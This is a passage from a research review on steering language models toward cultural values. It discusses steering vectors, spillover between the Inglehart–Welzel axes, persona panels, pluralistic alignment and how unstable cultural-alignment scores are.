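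Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early systematic check of this kind, tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet. The features were directions that an algorithm had found without labels. Moderate steering left general knowledge mostly intact but had unexpected effects. Steering with a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias also raised a measure of age bias by 13%. An anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration.

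### Moving models around the Inglehart–Welzel map

Dang and colleagues tested steering on both axes of the map, using dilemmas written by Gemini and set in families, workplaces and legal situations. They steered Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, with Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as target countries.

The checks on the dilemmas are weaker than they first appear. Although 296 of the 300 test dilemmas passed by majority vote, only 239 passed unanimously. The two human judges agreed on 87% of items, but this is slightly less than expected by chance given how often each passed an item, so they rarely objected to the same dilemma. The judges differed most about neutrality. The language model judge flagged 25 dilemmas as favouring one option, while one human judge flagged 15 and the other flagged none.

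The 65 Vietnamese respondents each answered the ten survey questions and three dilemmas matched to each question. The table gives the rank correlation between their survey and dilemma answers, with an asterisk where it was significant.

| Traditional to secular-rational | | Survival to self-expression | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | 0.65* | Homosexuality | 0.57* |
| Respect for authority | 0.58* | Happiness | 0.20 |
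| Children's autonomy | 0.41* | Signing petitions | 0.13 |
| National pride | 0.12 | Security or self-expression | −0.11 |
| Abortion | 0.07 | Trust | −0.30* |

Abortion was significant under a second test, which brings the total to six of ten. But one of the six, trust, has a correlation with the wrong sign. That leaves support for the dilemmas on four of the five questions on the traditional axis and only one of the five on the self-expression axis. With 65 people, the study could have missed weak relations, but there is little evidence that the second set of dilemmas measures self-expression.

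Dang and colleagues added each vector at the four layers where it changed answers most on the training dilemmas. The change in answers levelled off at a strength of about 0.5 to 0.6. The scoring may explain part of this, because the probability of choosing an option can't exceed 1.

They then combined steering with a prompt describing an average respondent from the target country. The table shows the distance from the country's position on the map for the unsteered model, the model with the prompt, and the model with both the prompt and the vector.

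| Target | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1.71 / 1.68 / 1.30 | 2.08 / 2.03 / 0.48 | 2.14 / 1.19 / 1.63 |
| India | 2.45 / 2.20 / 1.86 | 3.59 / 2.40 / 0.63 | 3.66 / 2.55 / 0.75 |
| Mexico | 2.65 / 2.76 / 2.05 | 3.81 / 3.48 / 0.59 | 3.90 / 3.02 / 1.60 |
| Vietnam | 1.80 / 1.53 / 1.14 | 2.97 / 2.87 / 0.30 | 3.05 / 1.18 / 1.67 |

Adding the vector brought Qwen much closer to all four countries and Llama slightly closer, but it left Gemma farther from Denmark and Vietnam than the prompt alone had. The prompt already stated the country's average answer to each of the ten questions, and the researchers chose the strength for each country that minimised the model's distance from it on other dilemmas. A model's landing near India on the map therefore doesn't show that the vector contains anything about Indian values.

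At a strength of 0.2, the self-expression vector moved Llama toward survival in all three settings, even though a positive strength should push toward self-expression by the paper's definitions. Qwen moved toward self-expression in workplace dilemmas and toward survival in legal ones, so its overall shift was close to zero.

A reversed sign somewhere in the analysis could explain the Llama result. Steering may also have worked partly by making the models less sure of their answers. All three started strongly secular and self-expressive. If steering only pulled every probability toward 50%, say from 0.9 to 0.7, both coordinates would drop together, roughly toward India, Mexico and Vietnam. This would fit Gemma's failure on Denmark, where the combined method moved it away from the country's high self-expression score. But confusion alone should have pulled the models toward the middle at both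 positive and negative strengths, and negative strengths moved them the opposite way. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help show how much of the movement was specific to the cultural directions, but Dang and colleagues did not report that control.

They did test general ability, using 1,000 questions from the Global-MMLU benchmark. Vector steering alone lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 56.1% in Llama, from 73.4% to 70.7% in Qwen and from 60.8% to 56.4% in Gemma. Accuracy dropped the most, to 53.0%, when they gave Gemma both the prompt and a vector computed under that prompt. The prompt alone lowered it to 56.2%, so steering accounts for less than half of that drop. For Llama and Qwen, the losses are small enough that sampling error could explain a fair part of them.

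### The entanglement ratio

Steering along one axis of the map also moved the models along the other. Dang and colleagues measure this spillover with the entanglement ratio

E = |unintended movement| / |intended movement|

A ratio of 0 means the model moved only along the target axis, and 1 means it moved equally far along both axes. Vector steering gave average ratios of 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. A ratio of 0.77 means the model moved at an angle of about 38 degrees to the target axis, close to the 45 degrees that equal movement would give. Adding the prompt lowered Llama's ratio to 0.53 but changed the others less.

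The paths for the two vectors nearly overlapped on the map, much as the Kantian and utilitarian vectors had nearly the same effects. But the two vectors on the map probably aren't fully interchangeable. If both moved a model identically, one ratio would be the reciprocal of the other, such as 0.5 and 2, so their average would be at least 1. The reported averages are below 1, so if they cover both vectors equally, each vector has some effect of its own.

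The ratio ignores signs, so a vector that has the opposite of its intended effect gets the same value as one that works. It also becomes unstable when the intended movement is small. Qwen's overall shift under the self-expression vector at 0.2 was −0.0013, so an unintended shift of 0.1 would give a ratio of 77.

Dang and colleagues suggest that the entanglement reflects a real dependency, because the two axes correlate at 0.474 across countries. An earlier version of the paper, *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Dang and Masud, 2026), went further and called the entanglement "a critical validation" of how the models map human values. The later version says only that it is "not necessarily an artifact".

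A correlation describes how closely countries follow a line, and E describes how far a model moves on one axis relative to the other. Regression is the most natural way to convert the correlation into such a ratio. If countries are equally spread out on both axes, a country one unit higher on one axis is on average 0.474 units higher on the other. The ratio predicted from the human data is then about 0.47, well below 0.72 to 0.81. If the spreads are unequal, the predictions for the two directions are 0.474k and 0.474/k, where k is the spread on one axis divided by the spread on the other. Their average reaches 0.77 only if k is about 2.9, which would mean countries are nearly three times as spread out on one axis as on the other.

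Even a perfect match would be hard to interpret. The correlation is across countries at roughly one time, so it doesn't show what would happen if one country became more secular. It also depends on how researchers build the axes, since varimax usually gives nearly uncorrelated scores for the cases used to fit it.

The template could also explain the spillover. Gemini's prompt described both axes, labelled the poles of every question "Low" and "High", and asked which option in each dilemma went with each axis. If Gemini usually matched the same option to both secular-rational and self-expression values, both sets of contrast pairs would contrast a generally modern choice with a generally conservative one. The two vectors would then be similar before any steering. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that spillover between word scales was roughly proportional to the cosine between their directions,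 so similar vectors would be enough to produce a high ratio.

The scoring could add to the measured entanglement, because a factor analysis usually gives every question some weight on both axes. If each self-expression question had a weight of 0.25 on its own axis and 0.05 on the other, a vector that changed only the answers to these questions would still have an entanglement ratio of 0.2.

Researchers could test these explanations with fairly little work. They could report the cosine between the vectors and count how often Gemini assigned the same option to both axes. They could then recompute the vectors from dilemmas in which the axes conflict, such as a devout activist organising a petition for more religious schooling. If the ratio stayed near 0.8 and the raw answers to both sets of questions moved, the coupling would more likely come from the model.

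### Prompts that move an unmentioned axis

Spillover also occurs when researchers steer with prompts. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026), seven commercial models answered 70 questions from an 8values-style quiz under 12 political personas. The choice of persona explained 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the progress-to-tradition axis, while differences between models explained less than 3% on either. As a control, roughly equivalent to a random vector in steering, one model was also tested with a neutral persona of similar length. Its answers moved by 3.9 points, compared with 37.8 under the extreme political personas.

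In a follow-up, Bućan and colleagues wrote four personas that each specified an economic position and a position on government authority. None mentioned progress or tradition, yet each model's score on the progressive-traditional axis varied by 32 to 62 points across the four. Each model's score on the economic axis, which the prompts did mention, varied by 50 to 83 points. The authoritarian free-market persona moved every model to the traditional side, while the other three left every model on the progressive side.

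They also asked directly for unusual combinations. When the prompts described someone economically left-wing and traditional, or right-wing and progressive, all seven models ended up, on average, 6 to 13 points farther from the requested corner than they did for the two familiar combinations.

This makes it less likely that the spillover in the Inglehart–Welzel study is specific to adding vectors. But the quiz is again a confound, because many of its questions count toward more than one axis. A researcher could check how much this matters by scoring an imaginary respondent who answers each question according to its main axis alone. If that respondent could reach the left-wing traditional corner, the scoring wouldn't explain why the models didn't.

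If the coupling is a real property of the models, it resembles only some people, mainly the politically attentive, among whom Malka and colleagues found that cultural and economic conservatism are correlated. So whether spillover "mirrors human data" depends on which people and which pair of axes a researcher picks.

### Language vectors against random vectors

Few cultural steering studies report results for random vectors. One that does is *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), which describes an entry in a language-processing competition. The team wanted models to give better answers to questions about everyday life, such as which sports men in Ireland most like to watch. They used language vectors rather than a culture vector. Each language vector was the average hidden state for sentences in one language minus the average for the others. Their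 system answered 86.96% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and came 7th of 17, while the winner reached 96.78%.

The ranking is weak evidence of what steering does, because the system also used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and a prompt naming the region. In later comparisons with the unsteered model, Al Ghussin and colleagues found gains of up to 1.5 percentage points for some combinations of language and region and losses for others. The average effect was below half a percentage point for any given configuration. The best layer also changed with the prompt and the type of question.

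Random vectors of the same length had effects close to zero, while the language vectors had more varied effects, including some clear losses. However, each random result is an average over four draws, while each language vector has a single result. Averaging four independent draws halves their spread, so part of the difference in variation comes from the averaging. Plotting each random draw separately would be fairer.

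The vectors could not have been very specific to cultures. Ecuador, Mexico and Spain shared one Spanish vector, and the researchers used Kabyle, a Berber language, for Algeria.

### Predicting which directions will steer well

Researchers may not be able to predict how well a cultural direction will steer from how well it separates its poles. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from personality traits to impersonating Marie Curie. The separation between positive and negative examples had essentially no correlation with how strongly the steered answers showed the behaviour (r = −0.045). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which excludes a strong relation but not a modest one.

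How well steering worked depended on the kind of behaviour. On a 100-point scale, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, while prompting the same model scored 87.9. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply knowledge. By analogy, steering a model toward deference may work better than steering it toward "a person from Vietnam", which also requires knowing about Vietnam.

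As steering strength increased, expression of the trait rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49 under steering and about 88 under prompting. A study that measures only the probabilities of "A" and "B" would miss this kind of damage.

Braun found that separation does predict success, and so did Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026). In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai report a correlation of 0.76 across six models and 38 datasets. They measured separation as the squared distance between the pole averages, divided by the total variance within the two poles. If two concepts both have pole averages 4 apart, but total variances of 8 and 64, their separations are 2 and 0.25.

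The two studies also measured different outcomes. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how steadily a model's preference between two fixed answers shifted as steering grew stronger, while Bas and Novak had a language model judge free text from one model steered at one layer. The adjusted measure therefore looks like a useful guide for multiple-choice tests, but it is less clear whether it predicts what a steered model will write.

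The adjusted separation doesn't show what the vector means. In a simulation with a known true direction, it correlated at 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched that direction, but the simulation's other features varied at random in both groups. In real contrast pairs, a nuisance attribute that differs consistently between the poles could raise the adjusted separation while pulling the vector away from the category.

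## Effects on pluralistic alignment

A vector can move a model's answers exactly as intended and still make the model serve people badly, because the people it serves disagree with one another. Pluralistic alignment is the aim that AI systems serve people with differing values and perspectives. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms:

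- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that a public finds acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism:** when asked to adopt a perspective, such as a philosophy or the outlook of a group, the model gives answers that faithfully reflect it.
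- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as the members of some chosen population do.

Each form has its own risks. Presenting every answer can create a false balance, adopting a group's perspective can reduce the group to a stereotype, and matching a population reproduces its harmful opinions at the rate people hold them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that researchers must specify whose judgments define success: a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup.

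### One vector in a divided country

Suppose people in a survey rate how far religion should guide the law, from 1 to 10. In one country, half answer 2 and half answer 8, so the average is 5. A researcher chooses the steering strength that brings a model's average answer to 5, much as Dang and colleagues matched countries' positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map. If the model now answers 5 every time, its average matches the country's, even though nobody in the country gave that answer.

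Whether this happens depends on the model's answers before steering. Suppose the vector changes the log odds between neighbouring answers by the same amount, β, all along the scale. If pₖ is the original probability of answer k, the new one is

p′ₖ ∝ pₖ exp(βk)

If the original answers form a bell curve around 8 with variance σ², the new ones form a bell curve around 8 + βσ² with the same variance. At βσ² = −3 they cluster around 5, and they don't split into two groups at any strength.

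But suppose the model originally answers 2 in 10% of runs and 8 in 90%. Setting β to about −0.37 makes exp(6β) equal to 1/9, which turns the 9 to 1 odds in favor of 8 into even odds. The average is again 5, and now the distribution is also right. So one vector can rebalance camps already present in a model's answers, but it can't create a missing camp.

In practice, steering may not always push a model toward the intended answer. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a fixed vector built to favour correct answers was tested in a Gemma model, where it favoured whichever answer already had the higher probability, even if that answer was wrong. The tests covered social bias and safety knowledge, but if cultural vectors behave similarly, steering could strengthen whichever view the model already favoured.

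For steerable pluralism, a single vector works best when a user asks for one pole, such as "answer as someone who wants religion to guide the law". It works badly for "answer as someone from this country", since no single answer represents both camps in a divided country. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that presenting the range of views may work better in such cases.

For distributional pluralism, the researcher could vary the strength, steering half the runs to 2 and half to 8. This reproduces the answers to one question, but not necessarily the way answers to different questions combine. If people also split evenly on free markets, independently of religion, there are four equal groups. Two strengths along one line can produce at most two of them, so at least half the population is missing from the output.

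Steering probably works against Overton pluralism, because pushing a model toward one pole makes it less likely to mention the other side. A researcher could generate answers at several steering strengths and have the model combine them, but the combined answer would still cover only positions along the steering direction.

Some common measures of error would miss these failures. The average squared distance between a model that always answers 5 and a random resident is 9. For a model that answers 2 and 8 equally often, it is 18, because half the time the model's answer is 6 points from the resident's. The first model therefore gets the lower error, even though no resident answers 5. This is a good reason to follow Sorensen and colleagues' advice to compare whole distributions.

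### The case for cultural axes

People who favour cultural axes can point out that an unsteered model isn't neutral. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared eight models' answers with World Values Survey answers from 66 countries and regions. It measured the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is how far answers must move, on average, to turn one into the other. The score is 1 minus the ratio of that distance to its largest possible value, so 1 means the distributions are identical. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt.

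The absolute scores are hard to interpret. In the divided country, always answering 5 would score 0.67, while picking numbers from 1 to 10 at random would score 0.86. Liu and colleagues therefore also checked whether the model was closer to each country than the average human distribution was. DeepSeek-R1 was about as close or closer to a few countries, mostly developed ones, and farther from most others.

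Naming a country in the prompt helps only partly. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) placed Gemma 4 31B on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The model landed among the Catholic European countries when answering as a "typical human", and moved only part of the way toward a particular country when told to answer as the average person from there. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) likewise found that models' portrayals of different countries were close together, near the middle of almost every dimension. Models can therefore understate differences between countries even though they often exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

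Correcting a model along an axis takes only example texts and one vector, and a developer can change the strength for each user or request. Diaconescu (2026), in *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, adds that steering takes up no space in the prompt. A company could also publish its vector and strength for critics to inspect and dispute, which it can't easily do with values that training has spread across billions of weights. Supporters can fairly answer the complaint that one axis is crude by saying that an unsteered model gives everyone the same setting without telling them.

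Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *From Word to World* that culture-specific adjustments can work. Their method, CultureSteer, uses data from a project in which people write the first words that a cue brings to mind. For "red", British people tended to think of "see red" and Australians of "red tape". The researchers trained two models on such associations from the United States, Britain, Oceania and China, then tested them on new cues.

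CultureSteer replaces the hidden state h with

h′ = h + εhW_c

where W_c is a matrix learned for culture c and ε is 0.001. Unlike a fixed vector, this adjustment depends on the text. The method also fine-tunes the model itself. The table shows how much of each group's associations appeared among the model's ten most probable words, as a percentage that gives common associations more weight.

| Model and group | Untrained | Best culture prompt | Trained without W_c | Full CultureSteer |
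|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, United States | 29.3 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 67.6 |
| Llama, Britain | 25.0 | 39.9 | 48.9 | 51.5 |
| Llama, Oceania | 23.3 | 36.8 | 45.1 | 47.7 |
| Llama, China | 18.4 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 27.3 |
| Qwen, China | 17.2 | 31.8 | 33.5 | 44.9 |

The full method clearly beats prompting, but in Llama, training without the cultural matrices produced 87 to 92% of the gain over the untrained model. That training may mostly have taught the model how people do word association. The matrices did contain culture-specific information, since using another culture's matrix in Llama worked about as well as using none. The best evidence for cultural steering comes from Qwen on China, where the matrix supplied about 40% of the gain.

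The trained models also did better on most World Values Survey comparisons, although Llama's score for the United States fell from 53.6 to 51.1. Dai and colleagues compared these scores only with the untrained models, so the improvement could come from the fine-tuning. The results don't show that a single line from traditional to progressive would do as well, because CultureSteer learns a matrix for each culture.

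### Whose disagreements count

The people who define the axes decide which disagreements a user can steer the model on. The Inglehart–Welzel map has no question about redistribution, so a model steered to a country's exact position on the map could still misrepresent that country's main political dispute. Adding axes helps, but someone still has to choose them. The coupling between the map's two axes also suggests that the vectors may be hard to move separately.

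Matching a country on a few cultural dimensions is also a poor guide to whether a model matches it on the others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) grouped countries by Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer. With one or two dimensions, the groups matched the original ones little better than chance. This was true of the human data as well as models' simulated answers, so a better model wouldn't fix the problem.

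National averages can hide the views of minorities. If 85% of a country answers 8 and 15% answers 2, the average is 7.1, and a model that always answers 7 looks accurate. Members of the minority would get an answer 5 points from their own, and they may most need the model to understand their position. If the direction also exaggerates the differences between groups, members of the majority get an exaggerated version of their own views.

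A single axis from "traditional" to "progressive" has no accurate setting for people who combine the two kinds of views. For a devout trade unionist who opposes abortion and wants higher taxes on the rich, the traditional end would misstate their economic views, the progressive end their religious views, and the middle both. Such people are common because cultural and economic views are only weakly related in most countries.

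These objections apply most strongly when a company uses the axis to guess people's preferences from their nationality. They matter less when a user chooses the setting, sees its effect and can turn it off. For example, a slider may be enough for a novelist who wants a more traditional character.

### Whether harm counts against validity

Suppose a company steers its assistant toward "traditional" for users in one region, and it tells devout women who ask about inheritance that sons should get more. Messick treats the social consequences of using a score as part of construct validity, because unexpected effects can reveal what the score means. If the direction had mixed religious vocabulary with support for male authority, the bad advice would be evidence that it misdescribes devout people, but if it accurately measured support for male authority, the harm would be a policy problem. Anticipating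 such effects also shows researchers where to look for flaws in the direction.

Other measurement specialists want to keep validity separate from ethics. *The great validity debate* (Newton and Baird, 2016) introduces a collection of papers on this dispute. Daniel Koretz insists that validity is not a matter of ethics, and Gregory Cizek considers it logically incoherent to include ethical evaluation in the concept. Michael Kane replies that validity can't be separated from ethics. None of the contributors denies that someone must evaluate how people use test scores, but they disagree about whether the word "validity" should cover that evaluation.

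For cultural steering, it seems clearer to report a direction's accuracy separately from the consequences of using it. A government could use an accurate direction to promote official values, and calling the direction "invalid" would obscure what went wrong. But Messick is right that consequences can be evidence about measurement. If complaints come mainly from religious people with egalitarian views, researchers should check whether the direction fails to separate religiosity from views on equality. Whether or not consequences count as part of validity, showing that a direction predicts survey answers doesn't show that steering people's assistants with it is a good idea.

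### Panels of personas and calibrated spread

DISCA, the method in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, represents a country by giving a model four personas instead of a single position. The personas are based on World Values Survey data, three for age groups and one for the whole country. For each dilemma with two options, DISCA averages how strongly the personas favour one option over the other. It then searches for a small refinement that no persona strongly opposes, and shrinks that refinement when two runs of the search disagree. Finally, it pulls the result toward its earlier decisions for the same country.

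The researchers tested it on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, using human judgments from 20 countries. Misalignment fell by 10 to 24% in six of seven models and by 3% in the smallest. These are the results for Phi-4, where lower is better:

| Method | Misalignment |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.454 |
| Prompt describing the country's values | 0.452 |
| Steering vector | 0.430 |
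| Prompt combining several personas | 0.364 |
| DISCA | 0.346 |

The comparison with steering is less conclusive than it seems because the steering vector came from the flawed persona prompts described at the start, only one of which named a country.

The role of disagreement is also doubtful. In the paper's May 2026 abstract, the researchers called disagreement within countries, "not consensus", the primary steering signal. But in the version accepted at NeurIPS 2026, their tests showed that most of the gain came from the panel's average and the pull toward earlier decisions. Removing the refinement slightly improved the results in all seven models.

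Giving DISCA the wrong country's profile made little difference. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a random or very different country's profile raised misalignment by only 0.001 to 0.003, while DISCA reduced it by about 0.09 in total. In a larger Qwen model, the wrong profile raised misalignment by about 0.02. Part of DISCA's success may come from making answers less extreme, which lowers the misalignment score.

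Averaging can correctly represent an evenly divided country on questions with two options. If two personas favour one option and two favour the other equally strongly, the model chooses each half the time. On a ten-point scale, the average alone isn't enough to show such a division. In tests on questions with several options, without the pull toward earlier decisions, averaging the personas' probabilities matched countries' answers better than DISCA did. DISCA also doesn't fully protect minorities. By its own measure of benefit, at least one of the four personas lost out in just over half the dilemmas.

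Abels and colleagues work with whole distributions of answers. They turn a real respondent's answers to the Inglehart–Welzel questions into a written persona, have a model answer other survey questions as that person, and average the answer probabilities over many respondents. In tests with 12 models and 10 countries, this usually predicted national averages better than prompts based on country or demographics. Predictions improved most for countries that models had represented poorly, such as Ghana.

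The simulated answers still varied too little. Raising the temperature spreads them out, but it also tends to pull the average toward the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues correct for this with

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) exp(βrₖ)

where rₖ is the value of answer k, T sets the spread, and β keeps the average where it was. They chose T using other questions, and the calibrated spreads were much closer to the human ones.

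Calibration can't create camps, though. Suppose a model's answers for the divided country form a single bell around 5. As T grows without limit, the answers only become almost evenly spread over the scale, with a variance of about 8.1. The real variance is 9, and nobody answers 5. The personas could supply the camps, because half of them would come from people who answer 2 and half from people who answer 8. But all the personas use the same ten survey questions, so disagreements outside those questions can still disappear.

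### Profiles of individual people

Another approach starts from a person's own values. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) summarises a person's past ratings in a written description of their values. These profiles were more informative than demographics for predicting the person's other ratings, and kept at least 70% of the useful information in the original ratings.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used 152 profiles from a survey of Americans. Each profile gives a person's score for how much they care about each of 19 values, relative to their own average. When the person asks for advice, a classifier rates each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this rating by the person's score and promotes the two values with the highest products. A devout trade unionist could therefore get answers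 that stress tradition on one question and equality on another.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The match is the rank correlation between the person's values and the values a language model judge found in the answer. A second judge rated how well the reasoning supported the advice.

| Method | Match with the person's values | Logic, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
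| Demographics in the prompt | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Relevant values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Steering vectors | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Steering vectors and relevant values | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Fine-tuned adapters and relevant values | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographics added almost nothing, which is a strong argument against guessing people's values from the groups they belong to. Steering vectors helped, so the problem with cultural steering may be more the use of one setting for a whole group than the vectors themselves. But the match was lower with every method for people who prioritised power, status and achievement, so personalisation would serve some people better than others. The change may also be hard for readers to notice. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked people to rate answers written with the relevant values in the prompt, ratings of the target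 values rose by only 0.19 points on a six-point scale.

In a bachelor's thesis, Diaconescu compared one steering vector for everyone with vectors for individual users. The vectors adjusted how toxic a Llama model's answers were, and the data came from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of model responses. The population vector brought toxicity up to 31% closer to that of the preferred responses, outperforming the individual vectors. However, the individual vectors more often shifted probability toward the response that the particular user preferred. One set did so in 59.9% of cases and another in 55.3%, compared with 54.3% for the population vector.

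This is weak evidence that a population vector suits the average while individual vectors suit individuals. With 197 cases, each percentage has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The 59.9% is also the best result from several strengths, which tends to exaggerate it.

Personal settings don't help when one answer has to serve everyone, such as a moderation rule for a shared forum. Sorensen and colleagues propose scoring such answers separately for each member of a "jury" and combining the scores with an explicit rule. Suppose each person's satisfaction in the divided country is 10 minus the distance between their view and the answer. An answer of 5 gives both camps a score of 7, while an answer of 2 gives one camp 10 and the other 4. The totals are equal, but a rule that maximizes the lowest score selects 5. The middle answer can therefore be a good compromise even though it describes the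 country poorly.

### When the alignment score itself is unstable

Khan and colleagues tested whether cultural-alignment scores are stable enough to support such comparisons. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

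The models were also prompted to answer like people from each country. With a prompt from earlier work, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from one another. With an automatically optimised prompt, the ratio fell to 1.94. Much of the failure therefore came from the prompt, but even with the better one, the models' answers were farther from a country's answers than other countries' answers were.

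These ratios may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. If the human data are national averages, a real person would often fail the same test. In the divided country, everyone is 3 points from the national average, while the averages of two countries may differ by less than a point.

When GPT-4o had to choose between saving lives in one country or another, its answers ranked the countries. Once Khan and colleagues let it answer that it had no preference, it gave that answer in every comparison. Many cultural steering studies, including the one by Dang and colleagues, also force a choice between two options, which can make a model that would otherwise decline to take sides look as if it holds a position.

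This instability weakens the claims of both supporters and critics. A model that moves closer to Egypt's survey answers after steering might not do so if the options were in another order. Researchers use the same kinds of surveys to show that models have a Western default, or that steering fails, so if the scores are unreliable, those findings are in doubt too. Khan and colleagues don't conclude that such evaluations are worthless. They recommend registering the design in advance and deliberately looking for changes that overturn the result.

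Comparing the steered and unsteered model in the same format removes any shift that affects both equally, but it doesn't correct for formats that change how well steering works. Suppose steering improves an alignment score by 0.05 on average, but the improvement varies between formats with a standard deviation of 0.10. A test in one format could easily show no gain or a loss. Averaging over 16 independently chosen formats reduces the standard error to 0.025, which is just small enough to detect the gain.
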